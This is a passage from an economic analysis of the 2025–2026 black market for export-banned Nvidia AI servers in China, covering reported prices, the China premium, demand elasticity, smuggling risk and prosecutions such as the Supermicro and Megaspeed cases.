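Start-ups have less money and more reason to look for something cheaper. One alternative is Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory. Its price in China rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. In the same report, the price of a B300 server roughly doubled, from about 4 million yuan to more than 8 million. Start-ups switching to the smaller card may have helped raise its price, although tighter supply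 would have had the same effect. Renting is another alternative, and some companies that could no longer afford a server were already considering it in April.

How state-backed data centres respond to price depends on how officials write their orders. A centre with a fixed budget has an elasticity of −1, since it buys half as many servers when the price doubles. A centre that has to install a certain amount of computing power by a deadline has an elasticity close to zero until the money runs out. Procurement records reportedly show Chinese public institutions ordering banned Nvidia hardware, but Beijing is pressing buyers to choose domestic chips.

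Speculators who expect the price to keep rising can respond to an increase by buying more, which adds to demand, and then sell once the rise seems to be over. Traders in Shenzhen keep chips in warehouses there and in Hong Kong, according to The Insider, citing a *Washington Post* report. How much of that stock is held for speculation is unknown. Some demand comes from outside China. One seller said that Russians and Iranians had been buying Nvidia chips from him for four or five years.

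### Where demand gives out

In November 2026, a trader named Wu at Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market quoted *Washington Post* reporters a price of about $3 million for a B300 server. He expected further restrictions by Washington or Nvidia to raise the price, but said that past a certain point demand becomes very low, which is bad for business.

If demand had an elasticity of −0.5 at every price, each price increase would raise the trade's total revenue, and Wu would have less reason to complain. His remark suggests that demand is becoming elastic near $3 million, as it does in the derived-demand example when servers make up most of the cost of the service. Another possible explanation is that a broker who earns a fixed sum on each server loses income whenever sales fall, even if demand is inelastic.

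April's rents give a rough idea of where the limit might be. They had reached 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, apparently for a whole server. A server then sold for about 7 million yuan, which an owner could recover with 37 months of rent. Recovering Wu's price of 20 million yuan at the same rent would take almost nine years, longer than most owners would expect a server to remain competitive. Either rents had risen steeply by November, or the remaining buyers wanted servers for something other than rental income.

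It is also unclear whether many people paid $3 million. Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*, a Bulgarian account of the same article, says the reporters could not verify that the B300 servers were in stock. Tom's Hardware wrote that servers apparently sold easily at such prices, but gave no sales figures. Quoted prices can keep rising after most buyers have stopped buying, because a dealer without stock loses nothing by quoting a high price.

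### The short run and the long run

Buyers also take time to respond to higher prices. Most AI developers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and have built years of code and experience around it. A firm that switches to Huawei's chips has to adapt and test that code, and its engineers have to learn new tools. So for some months after prices rise, buyers mostly spend more rather than buy fewer Nvidia chips.

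Over several years, firms can rewrite their software, design models that need less computing power and buy more Chinese chips. By April 2026, some of China's largest technology firms were scrambling for Huawei chips after a new model suggested the chips could perform at a very high level, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*. Jensen Huang has argued that China has enough energy to get by with a larger number of less efficient chips. High prices for smuggled servers make these alternatives more attractive.

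Research on tokens gives some reason to expect the same pattern among users. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Andrey Fradkin distinguished how users respond to brief and lasting price changes. He and his co-authors later suggested that firms may need time to decide whether and how much to use language models, so that small price movements have little effect but a fall over several years leads to much more use.

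Suppose the elasticity is −0.3 in the first year and −1.5 after five years, again only as an illustration. If enforcement doubles the price and keeps it there, buyers at first buy 19 percent fewer servers and spend 62 percent more. After five years they buy 65 percent fewer and spend 29 percent less than before the crackdown. Revenue from the trade would rise before it fell, and the early profits would attract new brokers. Much of the later decline could come from buyers who had moved to Chinese chips, so Chinese firms would not necessarily have less computing power.

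## What happened to chip prices in China, 2025–2026

The known prices of banned servers come from journalists who asked traders in China. No exchange or statistics office publishes them. Other outlets repeated these figures, sometimes with a different exchange rate or American price for comparison.

### The price of a B300 server

At the end of April, Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters that a server with eight B300 chips cost about 7 million yuan in China, up from about 4 million in late 2025. The series starts soon after the B300's launch, since Nvidia and its partners began shipping it only in September 2025. In June, traders told the *Financial Times* that the price was above 8 million yuan, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. Prices for September and October come from *倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300"), an account of the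 brokers in this trade by the Chinese business magazine *Caijing*. On 9 November, Downing's (2026) *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reported a price of $2.8 million. Later that month, *Washington Post* reporters collected price quotes in Shenzhen, which Tom's Hardware summarised. The early December figure comes from three resellers who spoke to the *South China Morning Post*, as reported by the blog Freedom Bunker.

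| Date | Price in China | Source | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan | Pan and colleagues | anonymous industry sources, looking back |
| April 2026 | about 7 million yuan | Pan and colleagues | four anonymous industry sources |
| June | over 8 million yuan | OODA Loop | traders' interviews with the *Financial Times* |
| September | over 15 million yuan | Caijing | quotes for servers in stock |
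| 10 October | over 17 million yuan | Caijing | quotes for servers in stock |
| 9 November | $2.8 million (about 19 million yuan) | Downing | reported black-market price |
| Late November | $3 million to $3.4 million (20 to 23 million yuan) | Tom's Hardware | quotes to *Washington Post* reporters |
| Early December | about 22 million yuan | Freedom Bunker | three resellers' statements to the *South China Morning Post* |

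The price rose most steeply in two periods, by 75 percent between late 2025 and April and by almost 90 percent between June and September. The first increase may have been smaller, because Reuters' April figure is at the top of the range Caijing gives for that month, 5.5 to 7 million yuan.

Nearly all of these are asking prices, and many of the people quoting them had no server to sell. Caijing followed Zhou Zijie, a professional reseller who flew to Shenzhen in August amid talk that 1,000 B300 servers were in stock there. One night he went to a hotel where a server owner was supposedly staying and found 40 or 50 people waiting, all brokers like him. When he did trace a server, its owner would sell only to someone who also ordered eight more for later delivery, so the buyer had to commit to spending more than the quoted price. After two months, Zhou had not completed a deal.

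The *New York Post* found online listings at around $3 million but could not verify them, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. People in the trade warned that many sellers might be middlemen or scammers. Brokers also pass offers around in chat groups, so outlets that report the same price may be relying on the same few offers.

Two documents are better evidence than a quote, and both show lower prices. A purchase contract that Caijing obtained on 8 September prices each server at 10.3 million yuan, including tax, for delivery within four to eight weeks. Freedom Bunker reports that Bloomberg found a Shanghai firm had pledged a rack of 72 chips from the same generation as collateral for a $14 million bank loan. The loan works out to about $194,000 a chip, or $1.56 million for eight. The rack is a different product from the eight-chip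 server, and lenders usually advance less than the collateral is worth. Still, both figures are about two and a half times the late 2025 price, so an increase of that size is well supported. The only evidence for the rest of the fivefold rise is what traders say.

### The China premium

The China premium is the price of a server in China divided by the price of the same server in the United States on the same date. The table converts yuan to dollars at 6.83 up to June, the rate Reuters used, and at 6.7 afterwards, the rate implied by Caijing's conversions.

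| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | China premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $590,000 | $500,000 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | $1.02 million | $550,000 | 1.9 |
| June | $1.17 million | $400,000 to $550,000 | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| September | $2.24 million | $550,000 | 4.1 |
| 10 October | $2.54 million | $550,000 | 4.6 |
| Late November | $3.0 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 5.0 to 6.8 |
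| Early December | $3.28 million | $500,000 to $1.2 million | 2.7 to 6.6 |

The American price is almost as uncertain as the Chinese one. The *Financial Times* reported about $400,000 in June, although Reuters' sources had said $550,000 in April. For late 2026, the *Washington Post* and *New York Post* give figures between $500,000 and $600,000, while third-party listings cited by the *South China Morning Post* range from $770,000 to $1.2 million, depending on the manufacturer. The low figures are probably what a large customer pays on a regular order, and the high ones what a dealer asks for a single server that is ready to ship. If so, a premium of about 6 is closer to a smuggler's gross markup, and a premium of 3 or 4 is closer to the markup a small firm pays because it is in China. Freedom Bunker's estimate is 2.5 to 4, partly because it converts 22 million yuan to only $3 million.

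Washington barred the B300 from China from the day it went on sale, yet in late 2025 the chip cost only about a fifth more there than in the United States. The ban alone therefore did not produce a large premium. Whichever American price is right, something that changed during 2026 must explain the rest of the premium.

Premiums had also come and gone before. In July 2023 a seller in Shanghai asked 125,000 yuan for a single A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Thriving underground market for high-end chips in China after US export ban*. Such chips cost more than $10,000 elsewhere, so the seller was asking at most about 1.7 times the price elsewhere. A year or so later, renting a server with eight A100s cost around $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in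 China*. Smuggled chips were by then plentiful enough to make computing power cheaper in China, despite the US export ban.

### Old chips, small cards and rents

Prices for much weaker hardware rose too. A server with A100 chips went from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Over roughly the same months, the price of the RTX 6000 Pro card rose as much as 2.6-fold and the price of the B300 server doubled. The increases for the A100 server and the RTX card are somewhat inflated because they compare a typical starting price with the highest ending price.

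An A100 server already in a Chinese data centre doesn't have to cross a border, and reselling it there is generally not a crime. Its owner faced no more risk in June than six months earlier, and had paid for the machine long before. Most of the price increase must therefore be scarcity rent.

A crackdown on B300 smugglers could raise the price of old servers by a larger percentage than that of B300s, because an old server's value responds strongly to any shortage. Suppose an old server earns 20,000 yuan a month in rent and costs 10,000 to power and house. If rents rise by half, for whatever reason, the owner's margin doubles. A larger rise for old servers is therefore not enough to conclude that demand drove prices up.

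Rents inside China are less well documented. Pan and colleagues reported 190,000 yuan a month for April. By June, rents in China had lost their earlier discount and matched or exceeded American ones, according to a *Financial Times* survey. In early December, one reseller said B300 rents had risen nearly 10 percent since mid-November, and another had no B300s left to sell or rent.

In June, a server cost at least twice as much in China as in America but rented for a similar amount. One likely reason is that Chinese firms could still rent chips abroad, so domestic data centres would have lost customers if they had charged much more. Many operators had also bought their servers before prices rose. Chinese firms that can no longer rent abroad have to pay what domestic operators ask, which would fit the increase in rents since mid-November.

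### The H20 episode of 2025

The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion worth of more powerful Nvidia chips entered China illegally in the three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. This is firmer evidence than the quotes from 2026 because it rests on sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals.

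Lee and Li report in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* that a rack with eight B200 chips, the B300's predecessor, cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan, 50 percent more than the standard price. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 2,000 and 2,400 racks. One distributor reportedly accounted for nearly $400 million of sales. Sellers advertised openly on Chinese social media and offered testing and after-sales support.

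*Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in 1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* reports that demand for the B200 soared after the H20 ban, and that the market went quiet when Nvidia announced that Washington would soon grant licences for the H20. Buyers who lost lawful access to the H20 seem to have turned to the B200, which was better but banned, and some lost interest once the H20 was due back. The B200 was already under controls and the rules had tightened only for the H20, so the H20 ban increased demand for smuggled chips without making them riskier to supply.

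The markup still stayed at 50 percent, which suggests that smugglers could find more B200s when buyers wanted them. But no price series for the B200 runs from before April to after July, so it is impossible to say whether the ban raised the price, or by how much.

In January 2026 Chinese customs turned back the H200, so buyers again lost a chip they could buy legally. This time the price of the banned alternative kept rising for most of the year. Evidently, either smugglers were less able to respond than in 2025 or demand had grown far more.

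### Arrests, rules and rival causes

Reuters' sources tied the spring increase to enforcement. They said prices had been climbing since early in the year and rose sharply when the grey market came under pressure, after the March prosecution of a Supermicro cofounder. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the sources also cited strong demand and uncertainty over H200 exports, and Pan and colleagues do not estimate how much each cause contributed.

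The sharp rise in prices between June and September is harder to explain, because the main American measures of 2026 came in January, March and November. Taiwan did act that summer. Investigators raided Nvidia's Taipei office in July, according to Freedom Bunker, and on 24 August prosecutors in Keelung announced charges against nine people over illegal exports of advanced servers, according to Caijing. Either step could have closed a route into China. But speculators were also rushing into the trade, and Chinese demand was probably still growing.

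The remote-access rule allows a sharper test because its date is exact. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS announced the rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later. The price of the B300 had already reached $2.8 million by 9 November, so about four-fifths of the dollar increase since late 2025 came before the announcement. The price then held at around 22 million yuan for some weeks after the announcement.

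Traders may have expected the rule, since Nvidia had already set a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese customers for partners that rent out its chips abroad, Downing reported. Both the quota and the rule raise prices in China mainly by increasing demand, because firms that lose access to rented chips abroad have to look for chips at home. The rule may also eventually reduce supply. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*.

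Growing Chinese demand is the strongest rival explanation for the price rise over the year as a whole. China's token use grew about sixfold between mid-2025 and February 2026. If smugglers could not expand their deliveries, that growth alone could have raised the price severalfold. Only the number of servers delivered could distinguish this from a fall in supply, because deliveries would have fallen if enforcement caused the price rise, and stayed level or risen if demand did.

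China's import restrictions also pushed prices up by keeping most H200s out, although The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) attributes the shortage partly to American conditions on the sale. The timing of the restrictions fits the start of the rise better than the summer surge, because customs had been blocking the chip since January and Beijing was letting some in by July.

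Servers also became more expensive outside China, partly because of a memory shortage, but by much less. By April the American price had risen 10 percent and the Chinese price 75 percent. Even at the highest December listing, $1.2 million, the American price had risen by $700,000 since late 2025, about a quarter of the $2.7 million increase in China. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that B300 rents were falling outside China in late November, so a worldwide shortage cannot explain why rents in China were still rising.

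Hoarding could have raised prices ahead of any real shortage. VietNamNet's *Chip AI Nvidia bị thổi giá 'điên cuồng' tại Trung Quốc* reports that one trader predicted a B300 server would cost $4.5 million within two months, because Nvidia would ship no more. Anyone who believed him could expect to earn 50 percent by holding a $3 million server until then, and each server held back makes the rest more expensive now. The price held steady in the weeks after the rule, which suggests that few traders were so confident. Hoarding is more plausible in the summer, when prices rose week after week, though nobody has measured it.

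Enforcement probably caused a good part of the spring price increase and some of the summer one. The dates do not support a more exact estimate.

### What a price of $3 million implies

The break-even formula can be turned round to ask how risky smuggling would have to be for sellers only to cover their costs. With the same symbols as before, the chance of losing a server is:

p = (P − c − A) / (P + F)

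If the lawful cost c and the avoidance cost A total $650,000 and the punishment F is equivalent to $1 million per server, a price of $3 million implies a 59 percent chance of loss.

That is hard to believe. To deliver 1,000 servers, smugglers would have to buy about 2,420 and lose 1,420, worth some $780 million at $550,000 each. That is far more than the nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures that BIS had announced by May. The BIS total is not a count of seized servers, and other countries make seizures too, but losses as large as the formula implies would be hard to hide.

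The chance of loss would also have had to rise more than tenfold in a year. In late 2025 the whole gap between the Chinese and American prices was under $90,000. Even if smugglers had spent nothing on secrecy, the chance of loss under the formula would have been only about 5 percent at that time.

Other assumptions help only a little. If a server costs $1.2 million in the United States and secrecy adds another $100,000, the implied chance is 43 percent. If the authorities catch one server in five, the punishment would have to be equivalent to a loss of $8.75 million per server. Caijing reports that regular orders start at 128 servers, so the punishment for the smallest regular order would have to exceed $1.1 billion.

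Orders for later delivery suggest how much of the price is scarcity rent. In early August, a B300 server for delivery in eight to twelve weeks cost $1.35 million. The contract of 8 September set a price of 10.3 million yuan, about $1.54 million, when a server in stock cost over 15 million yuan. A seller with weeks to find a server has no reason to accept less than the expected cost of buying it, bringing it in and replacing any that are lost. Under the same assumptions as before, the two prices imply chances of loss of about 30 and 35 percent, respectively.

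The remaining 4.7 million yuan or more was the price of having the server at once. Waiting six weeks should have cost a firm much less, since six weeks' rent was under 300,000 yuan at April's rate. Part of the gap may reflect fear of losing the money. Zhou told Caijing that servers in stock came from sellers who had broken earlier contracts. If a seller had promised a server for 7 million yuan and it was worth over 13 million when it arrived, the seller could break the contract, pay a 30 percent penalty of 2.1 million, and still make almost 4 million more than by honoring it.

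Such a penalty would protect the buyer fairly well if the seller paid it. But a contract for goods of illegal origin is hard to enforce, and some sellers disappear with the payment. If buyers saw a 31 percent chance of losing everything, that risk alone would explain the difference between 10.3 and 15 million yuan. The price for later delivery would then be a weaker guide to sellers' costs, because fraudsters can promise a server at any price.

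If the chance of loss is nevertheless assumed to be 35 percent, the break-even price is about $1.54 million, and roughly half of a $3 million price is scarcity rent. At a 20 percent chance of loss, the rent is almost two-thirds of the price. The share would be smaller if secrecy had become much more expensive since 2025. However, some of the spending on secrecy goes to people inside the supply chain who can divert servers, and they too earn a rent on their access.

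Enforcement could have raised the price even if the rent is large, because an arrest or a stricter check on buyers can reduce deliveries without much increasing the risk to the remaining smugglers.

The high prices attracted newcomers in 2026, including restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty salon owners, according to Caijing. Few could add to the supply of servers, because a regular order of 128 costs well over 100 million yuan. They competed for brokers' commissions instead. Zhou had asked for a commission of about 33,500 yuan a server, or 0.2 percent of the October price. The large profits went to transit companies outside China that could obtain servers.

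## How the hidden chip trade is organised

The companies that obtain servers for China mostly buy them as ordinary customers. Until the rule of November 2026, American law required a licence to ship such servers to China but not to Malaysia or Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The crime is lying about where the servers are going, or sending them on to China without a licence, so the people involved have most to hide before the servers reach China.

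Inside China the trade is often open. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a computer hardware outlet, found that people there regarded it as "just a market" rather than a black market. Several of them used the same saying, which means keeping one eye open and one closed. Hindustan Times reports that an account called "Compute Sisters" showed off a server with eight B300 chips on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

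Some owners even tell lenders about their hardware. The Shanghai firm's filing for a loan against its rack of 72 Blackwell chips gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg looked it up in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte of Taiwan had made the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A second firm described another Blackwell server in the papers for a 90 million yuan loan from a leasing company owned by a Shanghai government agency.

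Chip dealers in China can advertise, and some of their customers can borrow against the goods, so secrecy hampers them less than it hampers drug dealers. But Caijing warns that people in China who arrange the sale, payment or transport of smuggled servers risk prosecution as accomplices to smuggling. One seller showed a B300 server in a warehouse near the Hong Kong border but did not let visitors bring their phones.

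### From the factory to the data centre

A server maker such as Supermicro or Gigabyte buys chips from Nvidia, builds them into a server and sells it to a company that claims it will use the server outside China. That company, or a firm behind it, has a freight company send the server to China, directly or through another country. Brokers then find a buyer, often a data centre operator.

The final user of smuggled chips may rent the servers rather than own them. One group of investors told Caijing that they had built a data centre in Guizhou province with H200, H100 and B300 hardware and leased all of it to a large internet company. The internet company gets the computing power while the hardware stays off its books. This suits firms that fear American sanctions, and it means that purchase records don't reliably show who uses smuggled chips.

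Taiwanese prosecutors quoted by Caijing say that Nvidia vets the first buyer of B300 servers and requires a statement of how the buyer will use them, and that larger orders also bring a site inspection. In the case they brought in Keelung in August, the prosecutors allege that executives at the Taiwanese arms of Nvidia and Supermicro helped the smugglers and that another company put up the money. If that is true, part of what a Chinese buyer pays goes to people who are supposed to prevent the sale.

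### Three large cases

The largest case concerns Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its cofounder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. The company allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

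The intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The only sum that prosecutors explicitly say reached China is at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025, although press reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. At around $300,000 per server, $510 million would be some 1,700 servers in about three weeks. That sum is also about half of the $1 billion that the *Financial Times* traced for the three months after the H20 restriction, so a single channel may have carried much of the trade at that time.

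The defendants allegedly hid the missing servers by filling a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Supermicro's auditors visited in August 2025. In December, Sun helped stage replicas for an inspection and made false statements to a Commerce Department officer, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

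In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, that Chang is a fugitive, and that Alibaba denies reports that it received the servers. The court had set Liaw's trial for 2 November, but in mid-November Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* still described the allegations as unproven. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. Singapore's home affairs ministry says the company has given only limited help with the ministry's investigation, which Supermicro disputes.

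In the second case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small Californian firm, on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a three-count indictment that accuses him of using false paperwork and third countries to send restricted servers to China. In one transaction, he allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips for $7.6 million, about $280,000 each. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged accomplice soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Earthmade also received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. No court has tested these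 claims.

Prosecutors date Lui's alleged sales to 2023 and 2024, so his arrest probably removed few servers from the market of 2026, though it may have frightened other sellers. The Supermicro case had more potential to reduce supply. If most of the $2.5 billion went to China, this channel delivered around 4,000 servers a year, and its loss would help to explain the price rise in the spring of 2026. It is not known how quickly other smugglers replaced it.

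The third case, Megaspeed, has led to no public charges. The Singaporean cloud company split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips within a year or so, mainly for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to *New York Times* reporting relayed by UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*. Megaspeed and its affiliates had bought at least $4.6 billion worth by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in the aggregator HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. Renting those chips remotely to Chinese customers was not necessarily illegal at the time.

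American officials who visited one of the group's data centres in Malaysia in September 2024 found some chips still in their boxes. They suspected that chips were going to China but had no firm proof. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed's shipments differed by about 50,000 chips from what Nvidia had told the American authorities, according to LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026). The discrepancy could be due to smuggling or to bad records. The Shanghai firm that pledged the Blackwell rack says it provides services to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed moved the rack there.

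On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so anyone who wants to send them American goods needs a licence and can expect a refusal. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), from the blog Bot Mutiny, points out that the rule does not claim any diversion took place. Megaspeed says it obeys American export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

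The listing probably had little immediate effect on chip supply. Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its records, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

### Brokers, deposits and fraud

A seller who advertises B300 servers hears from real customers, but also from competitors, time-wasters and people who might report him. Zhang Yilin, a broker, told Caijing that sellers therefore use go-betweens, and that each one they add shields them from another risk. The go-betweens also keep a buyer from finding out who has the server, or whether it exists.

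They also keep the helpers ignorant of what the hardware is worth. Zhang says he brought two B300 servers from Japan to China in March and April. An acquaintance had told him they were worth 60,000 or 70,000 yuan each, so he thought 10,000 yuan would be a fair cut. He later discovered that the pair would have sold for more than 10 million yuan in Shenzhen. The break-even formula assumes that couriers charge for the risk they take, but a courier can't do that if he thinks he is carrying cheap computers.

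Brokers' commissions explain little of the price. Even ten brokers, each earning the commission that Zhou, the reseller in Shenzhen, had asked for, would add only about 2 percent to the October price. Secrecy hurts the trade more by making deals fail. Zhou's backer insisted on checking customers' funds before discussing a sale, but large firms that had already wasted time on false offers refused to show proof of funds. One supposed buyer sent fake screenshots of big bank transfers. Another claimed to represent a local fire-safety association and stopped replying when Zhou asked for proof.

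Genuine hardware can be hard to sell too. In September Zhang visited three warehouses in Hong Kong and counted at least four B300s, eight H100s and more than ten H200s. His customer agreed to buy four servers with restricted chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, but the two sides then argued over who would pay part of the Chinese value-added tax. Next, Zhang's group could not get its bank to send dollars to the seller. A trading company eventually completed the deal and took a share, and Zhang earned nothing.

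Buyers who pay a deposit before they can inspect the goods take a bigger risk. Zhang was helping a company buy memory chips. The company paid more than 8 million yuan, but the intermediary emptied his Hong Kong account and left for another country, and the company bore the whole loss. In a lawful sale, a bank could have held the money until somebody checked the goods, but few banks would knowingly do this for smuggled ones.

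*Caijing* describes newcomers to the trade from restaurants and bitcoin mining, but none of them closes a deal in its account. A trader told the *New York Post* that people he knew in the business had made about 100 million yuan a month. Both accounts could be true if the newcomers are brokers, who need only a phone, and the high earners are suppliers, who need access to servers and a lot of money.

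Buyers also lose the manufacturer's help. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and called smuggling "a recipe for failure" as systems grow larger and more complex. Some sellers offer their own after-sales support instead, and Gamers Nexus visited independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from broken cards and add memory to others. The lack of official support probably matters more for the newest hardware, because a shop that can repair a single card may not be able to keep a 1.5-tonne rack running. If so, it lowers what buyers will pay for a smuggled rack compared with an official one.

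### Do large smugglers have an advantage?

Enforcement is likely to favour large smugglers. A convincing fake customer needs an office, accounts and a warehouse, which cost about the same for a hundred servers as for a thousand. If they cost $5 million, they add $50,000 to the price of each server when the smuggler sells a hundred, and $5,000 when it sells a thousand. Stricter checks raise this fixed cost, which widens the gap. A large smuggler also spreads the compensation for risking prison over more servers.

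Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling, according to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, with more than $50 million in funding from China. The guilty pleas make this one of the best-established cases. Prosecutors called Hao Global a shell company with almost no assets and said that officials had stopped about $100 million worth of chips from leaving the country, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

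Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy servers from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026). Gerut reports that both orders failed, the larger because of a supplier's compliance checks. In a Florida case, prosecutors said a sham property company sent some chips to China before officials stopped two more shipments.

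| Case | Goods involved | What reportedly happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers | At least $510 million worth reached China |
| Earthmade | Over $300 million of servers | Smugglers sent them to China |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips | Some left the country; officials stopped about $100 million worth |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | 750 servers for $170 million, then 500 more | Both orders failed |
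| Florida | 400 A100s, 50 H200s, 10 supercomputers with H100s | The A100s reached China; officials stopped the rest |

The two largest schemes allegedly delivered the most before anyone stopped them. The more successful operators also had better connections to the lawful trade. Earthmade was an established dealer, and the Supermicro scheme allegedly included one of the manufacturer's founders. Size alone does not explain how much a scheme delivered, because Zheng's group placed an order larger than the whole Hao Global scheme and received nothing. If checks keep out people without connections to the lawful trade, they limit how many newcomers can compete for the scarcity rent, which would help keep prices high.

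These cases cannot settle the question, because small-scale smugglers who succeed leave no court record and prosecutors prefer large cases. Large schemes are also vulnerable, because they involve more people who might talk and someone may eventually ask to see a thousand servers in operation. Closing one removes more supply than catching dozens of small dealers.

### Stolen servers

Thieves can obtain servers without passing the manufacturer's checks. Californian authorities reported $356 million in cargo thefts in 2026, up 29 percent from $277 million the year before, according to a *New York Post* report relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The *Post* attributes the increase mainly to thefts of Nvidia hardware. Keith Lewis of CargoNet, which collects data on cargo theft, told the paper that thieves pose as truck drivers, pick up AI servers from warehouses and sell them abroad.

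The evidence linking the thefts to Chinese demand is weak. The totals cover all kinds of cargo, and the *Post* says only that China is the most likely destination. The report names no Chinese buyer and traces no stolen server to China. A server worth $550,000 in California would attract thieves even if China had plenty of servers, and servers had become more expensive in America as well. The price in China gives thieves a reason to sell there, but the amounts are small. If B300 servers made up the whole $79 million increase, thieves would have taken about 140 more than in the previous year.

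### What Nvidia could have noticed

Officials and other critics argue that Nvidia missed obvious warning signs. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, identifies the intermediary in the Supermicro case as OBON, a Bangkok company. Officials say OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity needed to run what it bought, and that all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation.

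The officials' figure is plausible. At $300,000 each, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers. At roughly 12 kilowatts each, they would need 100 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". It said that start-ups use its servers to raise money and secure data-centre space, and that American companies follow existing law rather than the law critics would prefer. This is partly reasonable, because a new cloud company may well order servers before its building is ready. But the explanation becomes less convincing as more servers arrive without a data centre to run them in, and it doesn't account for the servers that had already left for China.

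It is less clear how much Nvidia could have seen. OBON was Supermicro's customer, and Supermicro's cofounder allegedly helped deceive the company's compliance staff. Engadget notes that nobody has accused Nvidia of abetting smuggling. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, thinks the number of chips going to Southeast Asia should have been enough to alert Nvidia. He says he never got "a straight answer" about how the region could absorb so many without serving customers in China.

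The dispute over Megaspeed is similar. In October 2025 Nvidia said it had reviewed the company and found no Chinese shareholders and no evidence of smuggling, although it had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later asked publicly whether Nvidia had known its client and made a serious effort to prevent leaks.

Nvidia says that its cooperation has led to prosecutions and that smuggling is "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically" (NDTV Profit, *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). Smuggling ended badly for Hsu, but if servers really sell at the prices quoted in Shenzhen, it is very profitable for those who are not caught. Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether the server stays in Thailand or goes on to China, so its main reasons to look harder for smuggling are the risk of penalties, stricter rules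 and damage to its reputation.

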